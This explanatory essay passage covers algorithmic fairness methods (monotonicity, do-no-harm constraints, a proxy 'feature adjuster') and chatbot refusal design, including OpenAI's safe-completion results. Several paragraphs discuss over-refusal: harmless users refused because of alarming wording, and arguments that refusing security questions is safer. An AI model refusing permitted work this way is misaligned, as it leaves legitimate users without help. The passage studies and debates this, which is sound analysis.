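An automatic grader also scored answers to about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on requests with unclear intent and kept it about the same on clearly harmless or malicious ones, though safety was slightly lower on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, where the model offered warnings or alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

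The mistakes that remained were less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that the training method matters. However, OpenAI tested its own method, and the study did not measure whether harmless users who phrased requests in alarming ways got the same answers as other harmless users. The reward models also see the user's prompt, so its wording could still affect the scores. When a user openly states a harmful purpose, OpenAI's policy is to refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

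Safe completion also has a drawback that better judgments of intent would not remove. A licensed fireworks technician who needs exact figures gets the same general guidance as an attacker. Some security work requires the dangerous details themselves, and only something like verified access can provide them to professionals while withholding them from others.

Some later research still uses refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing effort to replace bare refusals with safe, informative answers, but its own method keeps the boundary between requests a model refuses and those it answers, and makes the refusals more constructive. A harmless user whose wording triggers a refusal would get a better reply, but refusal would still depend on the wording.

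Developers can make a similar change when they train against sycophancy by rewarding the accuracy of a model's final answer after a challenge, rather than rewarding the model for holding its position. The model then gets credit both for keeping right answers and for correcting wrong ones, as in Lee's formula. This reward doesn't reveal which users are right, but it no longer penalizes every change of mind.

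### Monotonicity constraints

A designer can leave the hidden variable and the target as they are and restrict the rule. A *monotonicity constraint* requires that improving a relevant qualification, with everything else unchanged, never lowers a person's chances.

A design that avoids penalizing proxies would prevent some of the strangest results in college admissions, such as higher SAT math scores counting against applicants in Fryer and colleagues' simulation. But a college would still have to meet its diversity target, so it would probably put more weight on addresses and other proxies instead.

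The constraint can also make selection less accurate. In Ray and Sethi's example, meeting the diversity target lowered the average score by 0.39 points without the constraint and by 0.51 points with it.

The hiring rule in the 100-applicant firm would pass the test with its proxy penalty unchanged. It always rewards experience, but short hair still lowers an applicant's chances.

### Do-no-harm constraints

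Designers use "do no harm" to mean several different guarantees. One version of Zafar and colleagues' method protects individuals by continuing to accept chosen people, but only those in the training data. Other versions protect groups on average.

Wang and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and change only the inputs of the group it serves worse. Their program searches for a distribution of features that would make the model perform equally well for both groups. It then adjusts the features of each member of the worse-served group toward that distribution before they enter the model.

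Giving one group the better-served group's distribution of features doesn't always reduce the disparity between them. In one numerical example, the rate at which the model wrongly accepts people is 25.1 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. Giving the first group the second group's distribution widens the gap to 43.6 points, because the same features predict different outcomes in the two groups. A distribution chosen to equalize the rates closes the gap completely.

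The method requires data on who belongs to the group at decision time, so it faces the same legal barriers as separate cutoffs. Members have a reason to disclose their group because the adjustment helps them on average. Some members may still do worse, and when the number of places is fixed, each place the adjustment gives to one person comes from someone else.

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, do without demographic data. Their program divides people into groups that it finds for itself and trains a model for each. Let R_k(h) be the error rate of model h in group k, let h_k be that group's own model, and let h_0 be a single model trained on everybody. The method aims for two conditions:

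- R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_0), so that each group's own model is at least as accurate for it as the shared model.
- R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for every other group j, so that no group would do better with another group's model.

Cai and colleagues point out that these conditions don't protect every individual. The groups also don't have to match sex or race, so women as a whole could do worse even if every group in the program does better. The conditions don't require equal outcomes either. In the 100-applicant firm, hiring only on experience would satisfy them and leave the rates at 40% and 60%. Because the method measures error against the records, a model trained on biased managers' records could satisfy the conditions by imitating those managers accurately.

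### The feature adjuster

A lender that finds a proxy can remove it, but then it also loses any useful information the feature carried. In November 2026, Sharma proposed a *feature adjuster*, which changes the proxy just enough to pass the distributional proxy test. It replaces the feature x_p with

adjusted feature = x_p + g(x_o)

where x_o stands for the applicant's other features and g is a correction that the program learns. Training minimizes

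M² + λ × average of g(x_o)²

M is a smoothed version of the test's main measure, the largest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature. The second term discourages large corrections, and the developer sets λ to balance this term against M. The program uses Z only while learning g.

Sharma tested the adjuster on 2018 census records from California, in a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for one racial category, which made up about 12% of the population but 29% of people without a high school diploma. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. At one setting, the adjuster cut the category's largest share of any education group from 29% to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that education had added. Adding enough random noise to get the same reduction eliminated all of that added accuracy.

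On simulated data, every feature that had failed the test passed it after adjustment. When those features strongly predicted the outcome, they kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy they had added before adjustment.

The adjusted feature is harmless only by itself. Suppose the adjuster subtracts five years from the credit history of every applicant with a pension. A lending model that receives both the adjusted history and pension status can add the five years back. Because the correction depends only on features the model also receives, a flexible enough model can always undo it. The full set of inputs therefore reveals as much about Z as it did before the adjustment.

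Sharma acknowledges that several features can together reveal a group even if each one passes on its own, and recommends checking for disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. But if a lender responds to that check by training the model to equalize approval rates, the training rewards the model for using whatever combination of features still reveals the group.

### Dropping the target or acting earlier

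Without a hiring target, the firm gains nothing by favoring long hair. One reason to drop the target is Fazelpour and Lipton's objection to closing gaps regardless of their cause. Cai and colleagues offer another from medicine, where making predictions less accurate for the sake of equality conflicts with doctors' duties to do what is best for patients and to do no harm.

The firm could instead address the cause, which is that fewer women than men have experience. Suppose a training program gives ten more women experience before they apply. Thirty applicants of each sex then have experience, and the firm can fill its 50 jobs by lottery among those 60. It hires 25 women and 25 men on average, without looking at sex or hair. Relabeling dialect data and adding matched harmless requests also address the cause, because they correct the data from which a model learned to use a proxy.

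Society can also reduce the damage that a chatbot's harmful answer does. In the bleach example, halving the damage was enough to let the chatbot answer both questions. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. If this makes those services harder to attack, companies will have less reason to refuse security questions.

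The reply is that such changes take years and are often outside the decision-maker's control. The women applying this year need jobs now, and the target gets five more of them hired. If discrimination by other employers kept women from gaining experience, hiring on experience alone passes that injustice on and leaves fewer women qualified for the next job. A chatbot company can't wait for every vulnerable system to be fixed either, since answering everyone in the meantime would help attackers.

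A firm can also keep the target while it works on the cause. If the training program had reached only five women, 25 women and 30 men would have experience. The best blind rule would then give up one or two experienced hires, instead of seven, to reach 25 women. But it would still use hair length to choose among the experienced applicants. Those with long hair would be certain of a job, while those with short hair would have about a 78% chance.
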